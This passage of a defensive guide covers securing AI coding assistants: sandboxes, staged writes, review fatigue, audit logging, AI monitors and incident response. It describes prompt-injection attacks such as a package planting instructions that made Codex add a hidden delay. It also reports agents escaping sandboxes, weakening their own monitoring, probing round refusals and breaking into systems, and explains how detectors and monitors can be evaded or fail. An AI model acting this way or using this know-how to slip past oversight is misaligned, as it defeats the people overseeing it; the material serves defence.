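| Credentials | None inside; the proxy adds the model key and the session's GitHub tokens |
| Actions on GitHub | Read the two repositories and the assigned issue, push to one new branch, open one pull request |
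| Files the proxy refuses to push | CI workflow files, editor tasks and the assistant's own settings |
| If any part fails to start | The session does not begin |

The GitHub tokens last at most two hours, including their one renewal. The proxy now requests them from the token service, so the assistant never holds one that it could leak. For requests to the model, the proxy accepts only the company's own account, which blocks the route used in Anthropic's case. The model's supplier still receives every file the assistant reads, and no sandbox can prevent this.

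The package mirror serves only packages it already holds. If it fetched others on request, an assistant could send data outside by putting it in the names of the packages it requested. A developer has to add any new package the assistant needs, so some sessions will have to wait. The tests use invented invoices and have no connection to the live or test billing systems.

Each month, about four of the company's sessions on deploying repositories contain hostile text. If such a session is in billing, the assistant can no longer send the code to a stranger or search a developer's files for passwords. It can still push a harmful change to its own branch, where CI runs only after a person approves it.

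### Signs that a sandbox is off or leaking

It can be hard to tell whether a sandbox is working, because the assistant completes its tasks with or without it. If a missing component prevents Claude Code's sandbox from starting, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox should use the setting that makes the program fail instead. Anthropic's separate runtime starts with its built-in rules if it finds no settings file in the usual place, so a normal start does not prove that the company's own rules are in force.

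By default, GitHub lets each repository's administrators decide whether Copilot's firewall is on and add addresses to its allowlist. An organisation's owners can control both settings centrally. If they don't, they should check the settings in every repository.

As with the isolation tests, the most reliable way to check the sandbox is to try what it should prevent. At the start of each billing session, a script tries to read a test file outside the project, contact an unlisted address, look up a domain name and push to another branch. All four attempts must fail. The script must also be able to download a package from the mirror.

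During and after sessions, the company looks for these signs:

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Weeks without a single blocked request | The limits are off, since ordinary work usually runs into them now and then |
| A blocked request to an unfamiliar address | An injected instruction, or a package that contacts its maker |
| A stand-in credential sent to the wrong site | Somebody or something is trying to take the key |
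| A request to the model service with an unknown key | An attempt to send data to another account |
| Unusually large uploads to an approved address | Data leaving through a permitted service |
| New hooks or changed settings outside the private copy | The assistant can write where it should not |
| A micro-VM still running after two hours | The clean-up has failed, and old code and data may be building up |

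When GitHub's firewall blocks a request from Copilot, the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. Most of these warnings will be about harmless downloads. Before adding the address to the firewall's allowlist, the reviewer should still find out why, for example, a two-line tax correction needed the connection.

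## Checking changes before they take effect

The billing sandbox deliberately lets the assistant push a branch and open a pull request. Harmful changes can also leave the sandbox this way, so a person or a program has to check each change before it affects anyone.

Branch rules check changes at the merge, which is too late for comments, labels and new issues because these take effect as soon as the assistant creates them. With staged writes, a separate component checks each request before carrying it out, so these actions are covered too.

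### From request to pull request in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers of Agentic Workflows assumed the assistant would try to read and change things it should not, and would misuse the channels it is allowed to use. Suppose the invented company uses such a workflow to correct the invoice tax.

The assistant runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. The keys for the model and for GitHub stay in other containers, which pass on the assistant's requests. The assistant corrects the two lines and commits them to its own copy of the repository.

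When the assistant calls a tool to open a pull request, the tool only adds the request to a list. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the assistant receives an identifier, which confirms that the tool recorded the request, not that anything has happened on GitHub.

The workflow's owner decides in advance which kinds of request the system will carry out and how many of each. For issues, comments and pull requests, the default limit is one per run, so a compromised assistant that requested 500 issues would create only one. But an outsider who can start the workflow repeatedly gets another issue created with each run.

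After the assistant stops, the system removes secrets from its output and starts a detection job. An AI model receives the workflow's instructions, the assistant's requests and the patch, and reports whether it detects a prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. If it detects any of these, the system normally blocks all the run's requests.

Otherwise a third job starts, the only one with permission to write. It fetches the latest version of the main branch, applies the patch on a new branch and opens a draft pull request. It also cleans the assistant's text by deleting hidden comments and replacing links to unapproved sites. Mentioning a bot in a comment can start that bot, but by default GitHub leaves the first ten such mentions in each output unchanged. A company whose other assistants respond to mentions should set this limit to zero.

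By default, if a change touches dependency lists, CI files or the assistant's instruction files, the job still opens the pull request but adds a review that asks for changes. GitHub warns that this review does not prove that the repository's rules require a person's approval. If a workflow has no reason to touch these files, its owner should choose the setting that blocks such changes.

GitHub states that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. But the agent can still modify it indirectly by making a harmful request that passes every check. Staged writes also do little about excessive read access. In the GitLost case, the private file leaked through a single comment, which the workflow allowed.

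### When the detector fails

By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the assistant, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. It may therefore have the same weaknesses, and Vyskočil and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trick one agent may also be able to trick a second. An owner can choose a different engine or add conventional tools, such as Semgrep for static analysis and TruffleHog for finding secrets. The conventional tools have faults too, but they don't follow instructions in the text they scan.

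A detector can also crash. GitHub's documentation describes a safe response, in which the workflow stops and applies nothing, but the system also has a more lenient mode that turns the failure into a warning. GitHub's *Honor detection continue-on-error when external detector result file is missing* (2026) records a test run in which the detector could not start because its program was missing from the machine. The detection job, which would have failed in strict mode, still finished successfully, and the workflow posted the assistant's comments with a notice that manual review was required.

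A company may be using the lenient mode without realising it. GitHub's *gh aw threat detection* explains that the detector runs in lenient mode if the relevant setting has any value other than "false", so misspelling "false" turns lenient mode on.

A warning is useful on a pull request because the request can wait for a person to review it. GitHub also withholds automatic merging when a pull request has a warning. A warning on a public comment arrives after the comment is published, so any workflow that can publish text should use strict mode.

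In strict mode, no work gets through while the detector is down, so staff may look for a way around it. GitHub allows this by letting people with administrator or maintainer access replay the requests from an earlier run, including one that the detector blocked. The system then applies the requests as if the run had succeeded. A sensible rule is that whoever replays a run must first read why the detector blocked it, and must not be the person who requested the work. For workflows with serious consequences, a company can also require a named reviewer to approve the write job before it starts.

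### Terok's quarantined copy

Terok, the open-source tool described earlier, relies on a person where GitHub relies on a detector. The assistant works freely in a git gateway, a separate copy of the repository on the user's machine, instead of in the real repository. It cannot read branches that are missing from the gateway, and its work stays there until the user forwards it.

Vyskočil and colleagues considered having the user approve every command instead, but rejected this because it demands constant attention and they expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. Their design assumes that the host machine and the isolation around the assistant remain secure, so it does not cover an assistant that escapes its container.

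| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Terok's git gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets a change out | Fixed limits and an AI detector, with a reviewer at the merge | The user |
| What it covers | Code, issues, comments, labels and other actions | Code |
| Cost to the assistant's work | It stops before its requests take effect, so it cannot react to the results | It sees colleagues' new work only when the user brings it in |
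| Cost to staff | Setting limits for each workflow, and dealing with false alarms | Reading and forwarding every result |
| Main weakness | A harmful request that looks ordinary to the detector | A hurried user |

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, pull requests from these workflows do not start CI by default. This keeps unreviewed code away from CI credentials, but the reviewer sees no test results until somebody starts the jobs or gives the workflow a token to start them.

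GitHub's design suits a company with many small jobs that run unattended, while Terok's suits a developer who would read the finished work anyway. The two designs can also work together, since a change that a user forwards from a gateway can still go through automatic checks.

### What automatic checks miss

Automatic checks are cheap, run on every change and don't get tired. Each looks for a particular kind of fault:

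| Check | What it looks for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Text in the format of a known kind of credential | Credentials in an unfamiliar format; confidential text that is not a credential |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in the code, without running it | Wrong business rules; a missing permission check that only somebody who knows the product would expect |
| Dependency checks | Packages with published flaws or known malware | A malicious package that nobody has reported yet |
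| Tests | Behaviour that somebody thought to test | Everything else, including faults that appear only for certain customers or dates |

Suppose a compromised assistant changes the tax rounding so that customers with large invoices pay slightly too much. The change contains no secret, dangerous pattern or new package, and it passes the tests if they use only small invoices. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that a mistake in security code can get past tests and static analysis and weaken a system without any visible failure.

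An assistant can weaken the tests it edits. As a simple way to reduce this risk, CI should run both the main branch's tests and the assistant's version of them on the new code, and list every test the assistant removed or changed.

An AI reviewer can detect that a change does not fit its stated purpose, which fixed rules rarely can. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, runs one on its internal and external pull requests. It examines the changed lines, classifies each change as benign or malicious, and gives reasons. Such a reviewer is a useful addition to other checks. Because hostile text in the code may mislead it, it should be able to block changes but not approve them.

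### How much attention an approval gets

A reviewer would need to know how the company calculates tax to spot the problem in the overcharging example. Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that anyone reads the change carefully.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also observed that users' attention declined, which is more worrying.

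Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. Its sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic then added auto mode, in which an automated reviewer handles the safer approvals. Auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, where the model oversteps on its own, before they run. This figure does not measure how well auto mode would stop an attacker.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often. They seem to let it work and step in when something looks wrong. This depends on the user being skilled enough to notice problems, and noticing them gets harder as the assistant's commands become more complex or several assistants work at once.

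Reviewing a pull request should be easier than answering a prompt, because the reviewer sees finished work and nobody is waiting for an instant answer. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) investigated whether attention also fades during pull request review. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public GitHub projects. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

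Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of the reviewers' work and the last. The median time between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is the most likely explanation, though they acknowledge that they could not measure code quality and that the agents received updates during the study. The fall in comments is not conclusive, because careful reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved.

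Siddiq and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents wrote between late 2024 and September 2025, and identified 1,293 as related to security. Among the pull requests already closed, projects had merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time to a decision was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and less than seven minutes for the others.

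Reviewers seem to slow down when the subject is security, but size explains much of the difference. Siddiq and colleagues measured size by the length of the pull request's description. Projects merged security changes about as often as other changes when descriptions were short or medium. There was a clear gap only among pull requests with long descriptions, where projects merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. The author also mattered, since the same projects merged 79.2% of security-related pull requests from people.

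The seven-minute median may be a poor guide to review in a typical company. Only 22 repositories produced half of all the pull requests. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of them, and projects usually closed those within minutes. Some developers may have been merging work they had just requested. The data also cannot show how many harmful changes got through, because merged code is not necessarily sound.

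Other research suggests that people can take part in a review without inspecting the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, and people often guided the agent instead of examining its work independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Extra rounds take time but may not mean closer inspection, since a reviewer can ask three times for a better test without reading the rest of the change.

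### Fewer approvals and smaller changes

The evidence on approval prompts favours asking people for fewer decisions so they can focus on the important ones. An assistant might run 60 commands to correct a program's invoice tax calculation. A colleague who approves every command would probably learn less about the result than one who reads the two lines of code that changed.

The objection is that finished work can be very large. Sixty approvals may be tedious, but a reviewer is also unlikely to check 3,000 changed lines carefully before giving a single approval. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, security changes with long descriptions took a median of 16.5 hours to close, while those with short or medium descriptions closed within minutes. Longer changes may also be harder in other ways, so size is probably not the only cause.

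A company that requires few approvals can still keep each change readable by limiting its size. GitHub's default limit for a staged patch is 4,096 KB. At 40 characters a line, that is about 100,000 lines, far more than anyone can review. The owner can lower the limit to 16 KB, for example, which allows about 400 lines. Larger tasks then have to be split into several pull requests, each with its own purpose. One person should read all of them, because a reviewer who sees only one may not notice what they do together.

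Approvals work best just before a step that is hard to undo, such as merging code that will be deployed, publishing text or changing what CI runs. A command inside a disposable sandbox rarely needs approval.

### Reading the change instead of the summary

Assistants write clear summaries of their work, so a busy reviewer may be tempted to read only those. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test that shows the danger. The researchers gave Codex a small project that relied on a malicious package they had written. The package planted false instructions in a file that Codex treats as project guidance.

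The researchers asked Codex to change a greeting. It added a five-minute delay to the program, and the pull request summary omitted it. The delay was clearly visible in the changed lines, so a reviewer who read them could have caught it.

OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package. That is a fair point, because the package could already run its own code. But the package also used the assistant to change the project's source, and that change could remain after somebody removed the package. NVIDIA recommends using exact package versions, protecting instruction files and watching for unexpected changes to them. A sandbox that made the instruction file read-only would have blocked this route.

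Having a second AI write the summary does not solve the problem, because it reads the same code and may be misled in the same way. Summaries can also be incomplete even when there is no attack. Siddiq and colleagues found that agents often add login or permission code as part of a broader feature, without describing the pull request as a security change. A company that sends only pull requests labelled "security" to its specialists would miss these changes.

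A summary is still useful to compare with the changed lines. If the lines include something the summary does not explain, the reviewer should ask why before approving.

The approval should apply only to the lines the reviewer has read, so the branch rules cancel it when new commits arrive. Git calculates each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and history, and any alteration produces a new one. An approval tied to this identifier therefore lapses when the change is altered.

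The result of an automatic check should apply only to the version of the code it examined. GitHub lets a workflow attach the result of an AI check to a pull request's newest commit, even if somebody has replaced the branch since the workflow was triggered. Code that the check never examined could then receive a pass. The default setting attaches the result to the version that triggered the workflow, which is safer for a security check.

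If colleagues have merged other work into the main branch since the assistant started, GitHub's write job tries to apply the patch to the newer code, which the assistant and the detector may not have seen. The tests should run on the combined version. If somebody has to resolve a conflict by hand after the approval, the result needs a new approval.

### Routing 1,000 pull requests

The invented company starts with its billing repository, where it turns the assistant's push into a staged write. The proxy holds the push until the session has ended. A separate job then scans the patch for secrets, checks its size and rejects changes to the forbidden files before the branch appears on GitHub. If any check crashes, the push does not go ahead.

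A component outside the sandbox then sorts the company's 1,000 monthly pull requests by the repository and files they change, so the assistant's titles and summaries cannot influence the sorting.

The calculation assumes that pull requests are spread across the tiers in the same way as sessions, so 8% of them, or 80, are in deploying repositories, 240 are in internal repositories and 680 are in non-production ones. It also assumes that one in ten pull requests in each tier changes a sensitive file, such as a CI workflow or a dependency list, and that none exceeds 400 lines. The reading times include a second look after corrections.

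| Route | Pull requests | Who reads them | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying repositories | 80 | A member of the owning team | 30 | 40 |
| Internal repositories | 240 | A colleague | 15 | 60 |
| Non-production, ordinary files | 612 | A colleague reads 61 of them, chosen at random | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive files in any tier | 100 | The owner of the file | 15 | 25 |
| Total | | | | 135 |

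The last route includes 68 pull requests from non-production repositories. The other 32 are already counted in the first two rows, and the owner's check is in addition to the ordinary review.

Until now, every merge in a non-production repository also needed a colleague's approval. At ten minutes each, those 680 reviews took 113 hours, almost half of the 238-hour total. The company no longer requires this approval for ordinary files, because a harmful merge in these repositories cannot reach customers and the code still needs a reviewed pull request before it enters a live product.

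This saves 103 hours a month. The company could use 40 of those hours to double the reading time for the deploying repositories and still save 63. The estimate is most sensitive to the internal tier, where five extra minutes per pull request would add 20 hours.

The new routes give reviewers more time, but reviewers can still fall into approving changes out of habit. About four sessions a month in the deploying repositories contain hostile text. If one session in five leads to a pull request, as in the company overall, those four produce slightly less than one pull request a month. Reviewers would therefore read about 100 pull requests for each one that came from a session with hostile text, and even that one would usually be sound.

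Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person examine some of the changes when one reviewer has approved many in a row. The number of consecutive approvals that should raise suspicion depends on how often a careful reviewer would approve. If 80% of changes deserve approval, and each decision is independent, the chance that any particular 20 decisions are all approvals is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If 93% deserve approval, the chance is 23%, so a run of 20 gives little reason for suspicion.

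The company sets a separate threshold for each team, based on that team's usual approval rate. When a billing reviewer exceeds the threshold, a colleague rereads the last five approved changes, which takes about two and a half hours.

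## Monitoring activity and responding to alerts

A pull request shows the finished change, but not which files the assistant read, which addresses it contacted or which credentials it tried. About 4,000 of the invented company's monthly sessions end without a pull request, so a reviewer has nothing to read. A compromised assistant could do harm in any of these sessions, and the company could find out only from records of the assistant's activity.

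### What to record and where to keep it

Five kinds of record cover most of what the people handling an incident will need:

| Record | What to include | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Repository events | Pushes, clones, merges and settings changes, with the identity and token behind each | What the assistant changed or copied |
| Tool calls | Each command or request, with its full result | What the assistant had read before it acted |
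| Network requests | The address, the amount of data sent, and whether the sandbox allowed it | Whether data left, and where it went |
| Credential use | Which session received which token, and when | What to revoke |
| CI runs | Who or what started the job, the version of the code, and the credentials it loaded | Whether unapproved code ran with a powerful token |

All five should carry the same session identifier; otherwise someone will have to match events by their timestamps. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists such an identifier for GitHub's own agents, along with the person who started the session.

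GitHub's audit log has gaps that a company has to fill itself. It omits the prompts that developers send to Copilot from their own machines, and GitHub mentions that some companies write custom hooks to capture these. It records API requests only if an administrator turns this on, and then only those relevant to security. An assistant might therefore read a private file without the log recording it, so the company's own proxy should log every request it passes on.

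GitHub keeps most events for up to six months but Git events, such as pushes and clones, for only seven days, according to its *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. Incidents can go unnoticed for far longer than seven days. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company noticed 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). A company that took that long to discover a suspicious clone would find no record of it on GitHub.

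Enterprise customers can avoid this by copying events to outside storage as they happen. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that GitHub needs permission only to write there, so its credential cannot read or delete old logs. But on Amazon's storage service, permission to write a file also allows replacing one with the same name, so customers should set the storage to keep earlier versions.

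The stream can also stop. If someone pauses it, GitHub holds events for seven days, then starts losing the oldest. After three weeks, it keeps no events from the pause. GitHub checks each stream once a day and emails the owners if the configuration is wrong. An alert after an hour without events on a working day would reveal a stopped stream sooner.

The assistant should have no access to the stored logs, the monitor or the list of people who receive alerts. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour during ordinary coding work, and in one case the monitor kept running but its alerts reached nobody (SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*). Few employees should have access to the logs, because full session records contain confidential code and customers' complaints.

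### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies run endpoint detection software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. Cowork contained Claude by running it in a virtual machine, but this isolation also blocked the security software from monitoring activity inside, because the virtual machine looked like a single process from outside.

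Anthropic now lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. It advises anyone building a similar product to raise this limitation with security teams early.

Removing the virtual machine to regain visibility would usually be a mistake, because the virtual machine prevents harm that monitoring software could at best detect. Recording activity at the boundary makes more sense. The proxy outside the billing sandbox can log every request and push in real time, and the assistant cannot alter that log.

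The proxy cannot detect which commands the assistant runs or which files it opens inside the micro-VM. The assistant's software can send out a record of both, but an attacker who controls the micro-VM could falsify it. The company therefore compares this record with the proxy's log. A logged request that matches no command in the session's record raises an alert, because something inside the micro-VM is acting without leaving a record.

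### Fixed rules and AI monitors

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated event occurs. The best rules describe events that ordinary work never causes. The invented company starts with four:

- Somebody uses a canary token.
- A workflow file changes on a branch that the assistant pushed. No session token permits this, so one of them must have the wrong permissions.
- A session reads a repository other than the one its task concerns or the shared build scripts.
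- The assistant opens a pull request or posts a comment outside the company's own organisation.

Such rules are fast, need few resources and are immune to prompt injection. But they detect only what somebody anticipated. None of the four would raise an alert if an assistant altered the tax rounding to overcharge customers.

An AI monitor reads a session and judges whether the actions fit the task. The threat detection described earlier examines one proposed change, while a session monitor can also see how the assistant arrived at it. This matters most in long sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack. Contributors to the public project it was working on were asked to submit results as pull requests, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and opened one.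 The fourth rule would have raised an alert at the end of that hour, but a session monitor could have noticed the earlier attempts to get out.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it and alerts the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low rating was partly due to luck.

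OpenAI relies on monitors that read the model's reasoning, because models often state openly that they are about to get round a restriction. But the AISI exercise suggested that reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Diario TI reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that in one incident involving Mythos 5 a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once on the actions alone, keeps the advantages of both but roughly doubles the cost.

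The monitor reads the same hostile text as the assistant, so it should have no tools and return only a verdict with its reasons. The same limits should apply to any AI that staff use to search the logs after an incident. Anthropic warns that when agents read everything, the tools for investigating an attack become targets too.

### Checking before an action or after it

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, but it delays the work and can draw only on the session so far. Reviewing the action afterwards avoids the delay and makes the full record available, though it may come too late to prevent harm. In the GitLost case, the private file became public as soon as the assistant posted its comment, so an alert ten seconds later would not have prevented the exposure.

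Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, arguing that once hostile text has steered the assistant into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. This is true if the log records only calls. The main reason to store full results as well, despite the space they take, is that reviewers can then find the hostile text the assistant read.

During training, OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alert, because penalising visible misconduct might teach the model to hide it. This gives OpenAI a reason to check actions afterwards rather than block them. A company that uses a model without training it can block actions without that concern.

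For changes to code, the invented company can have most of the benefits of both. If the billing proxy holds each push until the monitor returns a verdict, the monitor can read the whole session before the branch appears on GitHub. This delay rarely holds anyone up, because the assistant has already finished and a colleague would seldom start the review within half an hour. The company adopts this for its three deploying repositories. In the other 37, the monitor reads sessions after they end. The fixed rules run live in all 40.

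### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, within 30 minutes of the session's end. The monitor assigned each suspicious case a category and a severity. Reviewers saw only the sessions it flagged, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

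Over five months, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects. OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed, so the small number of alerts is weak evidence that misbehaviour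 was rare.

Companies can expect alerts to lead them to fix their own instructions more often than to catch an attacker. In one case, an agent that was refused access tried several ways round the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar cases less common but did not end them. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on about a million coding tasks and found that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, according to Diario TI.

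In October 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They estimated that in July only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring (CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

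A week later, OpenAI described an expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its four layers. First, small classifiers called activation probes examine patterns inside the model and pass anything doubtful, plus a random 5% of the rest, to an AI reviewer. The reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Activity from internal coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. For sensitive work, including internal coding, a further investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other system data to determine whether to alert a person.

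The most important change for coding agents is that the reviewer now reads the agent's work at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its context, instead of waiting for the session to end. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system's coverage has also grown to include all internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By 18 November it included all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

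OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In this replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. No alert came during the real incident because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the tests in which the incident began (Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026)). The replay reconstructed a known attack, but a live case in September gives some evidence that the monitors also work in real use. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

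Alerts from everyday coding do not get such a fast response. Outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI pages staff only during working hours, and it has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic, Diario TI reports. OpenAI also does not routinely pass flagged sessions from outside deployments to its own reviewers, so customers should not assume that it is watching on their behalf. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and inform the user, and enterprise customers can set up alerts to their own security teams.

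A company can easily measure its own monitoring coverage. The invented company's token service records how many sessions it has supplied with tokens, and the monitor records how many it has read. Comparing the two daily shows any session that was not checked. METR and Redwood similarly advised OpenAI to confirm that monitoring takes place and to retest it regularly (Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*). Reading only a sample is a poor substitute for reading every session. Anthropic monitored 0.2% of the part of its traffic that included the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. At the same rate, the invented company would read 10 of its 5,000 sessions.

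### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one of the company's 5,000 monthly sessions is compromised. The monitor detects 90% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it raises 0.9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (1% of 4,999), so fewer than 2% of its alerts are true.

In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are compromised, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

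*d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 1 in 5,000, raising detection from 90% to 100% increases the share of alerts that come from real compromises only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Keeping detection at 90% and cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 15%. When compromises are rare, the false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate to the people who read the alerts.

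Nobody knows the true value of *b*. The company's earlier estimates ranged from one compromised session in 20 months to six or seven every month. About one alert in 1,100 would be real at the low end, and about one in ten at the high end.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts before they reach a person. Suppose an investigating model reads each flagged session alongside the network and CI logs, confirming 90% of the real cases and dismissing 95% of the false ones. The company would be left with 0.81 true alerts and 2.5 false ones a month, so about a quarter would be real. But overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%.

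This calculation assumes that whatever misled the first check won't also mislead the second. If the same model reads the same transcript again, it may well repeat its mistakes. The table includes a version in which the second check dismisses only half of the false alerts. It also includes a canary token, assuming that one compromised session in five uses the token and that the token causes one false alarm in 100,000 sessions.

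| Method | True alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor alone | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| AI monitor, then a second check with other evidence | 0.81 | 2.5 | 24% |
| AI monitor, then a second check that repeats many of its mistakes | 0.81 | 25 | 3% |
| Canary token | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% |

The canary misses most compromises, but an alert from it is worth interrupting somebody's dinner for. An alert from the monitor alone is not.

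False alarms are a much bigger problem at OpenAI's volume. Even 10 million sessions with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alerts, which explains why OpenAI puts several layers between the first reviewer and a person. Its 1,000 moderate alerts amount to at most one in 10,000 sessions. At that rate, the hypothetical company would see one alert every two months. Its staff would have little to review, but the monitor might be missing a great deal.

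If each alert takes 20 minutes to examine, 50 a month take about 17 hours. The company has a person read every alert from the 400 sessions on deploying repositories, where the harm could be greatest, so detection there stays at 90%. About four of those alerts a month are false. The other 4,600 sessions go through the second check, which reduces 46 false alerts to about two. Examining the alerts from both groups takes roughly two hours a month.

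### The Amazon Q compromise

Once an alert turns out to be real, the company has to act in a sensible order. Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced this in July 2025, when an attacker got malicious code into a release of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the CI configuration for the assistant's editor extension held a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

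AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code from the repository and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 so that nobody else could install it. The malicious code reached customers but could not run because it contained a syntax error. A more careful attacker would have got past every layer AWS had in place before the release.

AWS published its bulletin at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July. It first said that security researchers had reported an attempted change and that the issue had not affected end users. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that the code had gone out with the extension. The bulletin gives the order of AWS's actions but not the times of the malicious commit, the release or the discovery, so readers cannot work out how long each stage took. A company should record these times during an incident because they show which stage was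 slow.

### What to do, in order

**Suspending the assistant** means stopping new sessions and freezing the running ones. Shutting a sandbox down would destroy evidence, so the freeze has to override any automatic clean-up, such as the two-hour limit on billing sessions.

Responders should use the access map to revoke every credential the assistant could have reached, including those of CI jobs. They then have to try each old credential to confirm that it fails, as Cline learned to do. They should keep the replacements out of CI until its jobs are clean, because the attacker may otherwise collect those too.

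Responders should stop CI and releases because a job that has already started can publish bad code without further action by the attacker, and cached files or long-lived machines can affect later jobs. Revoking credentials normally comes first, since a stolen credential can be used from anywhere, but stopping a release that is already under way is more urgent. If two people are on duty, they can do both at once.

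Responders should look for every change the assistant made, including changes to branches, tags, comments, packages and settings as well as merged code. The search should start from the earliest suspicious event, which may be well before the alert, and include every other session that read the same hostile text. In a second bulletin about the July attack, AWS (2025) advised customers to search their Git logs for unusual activity by the credentials they had given to its build service. After researchers demonstrated a later flaw, AWS (2026) audited its build logs and account records and concluded from them that nobody else had exploited it.

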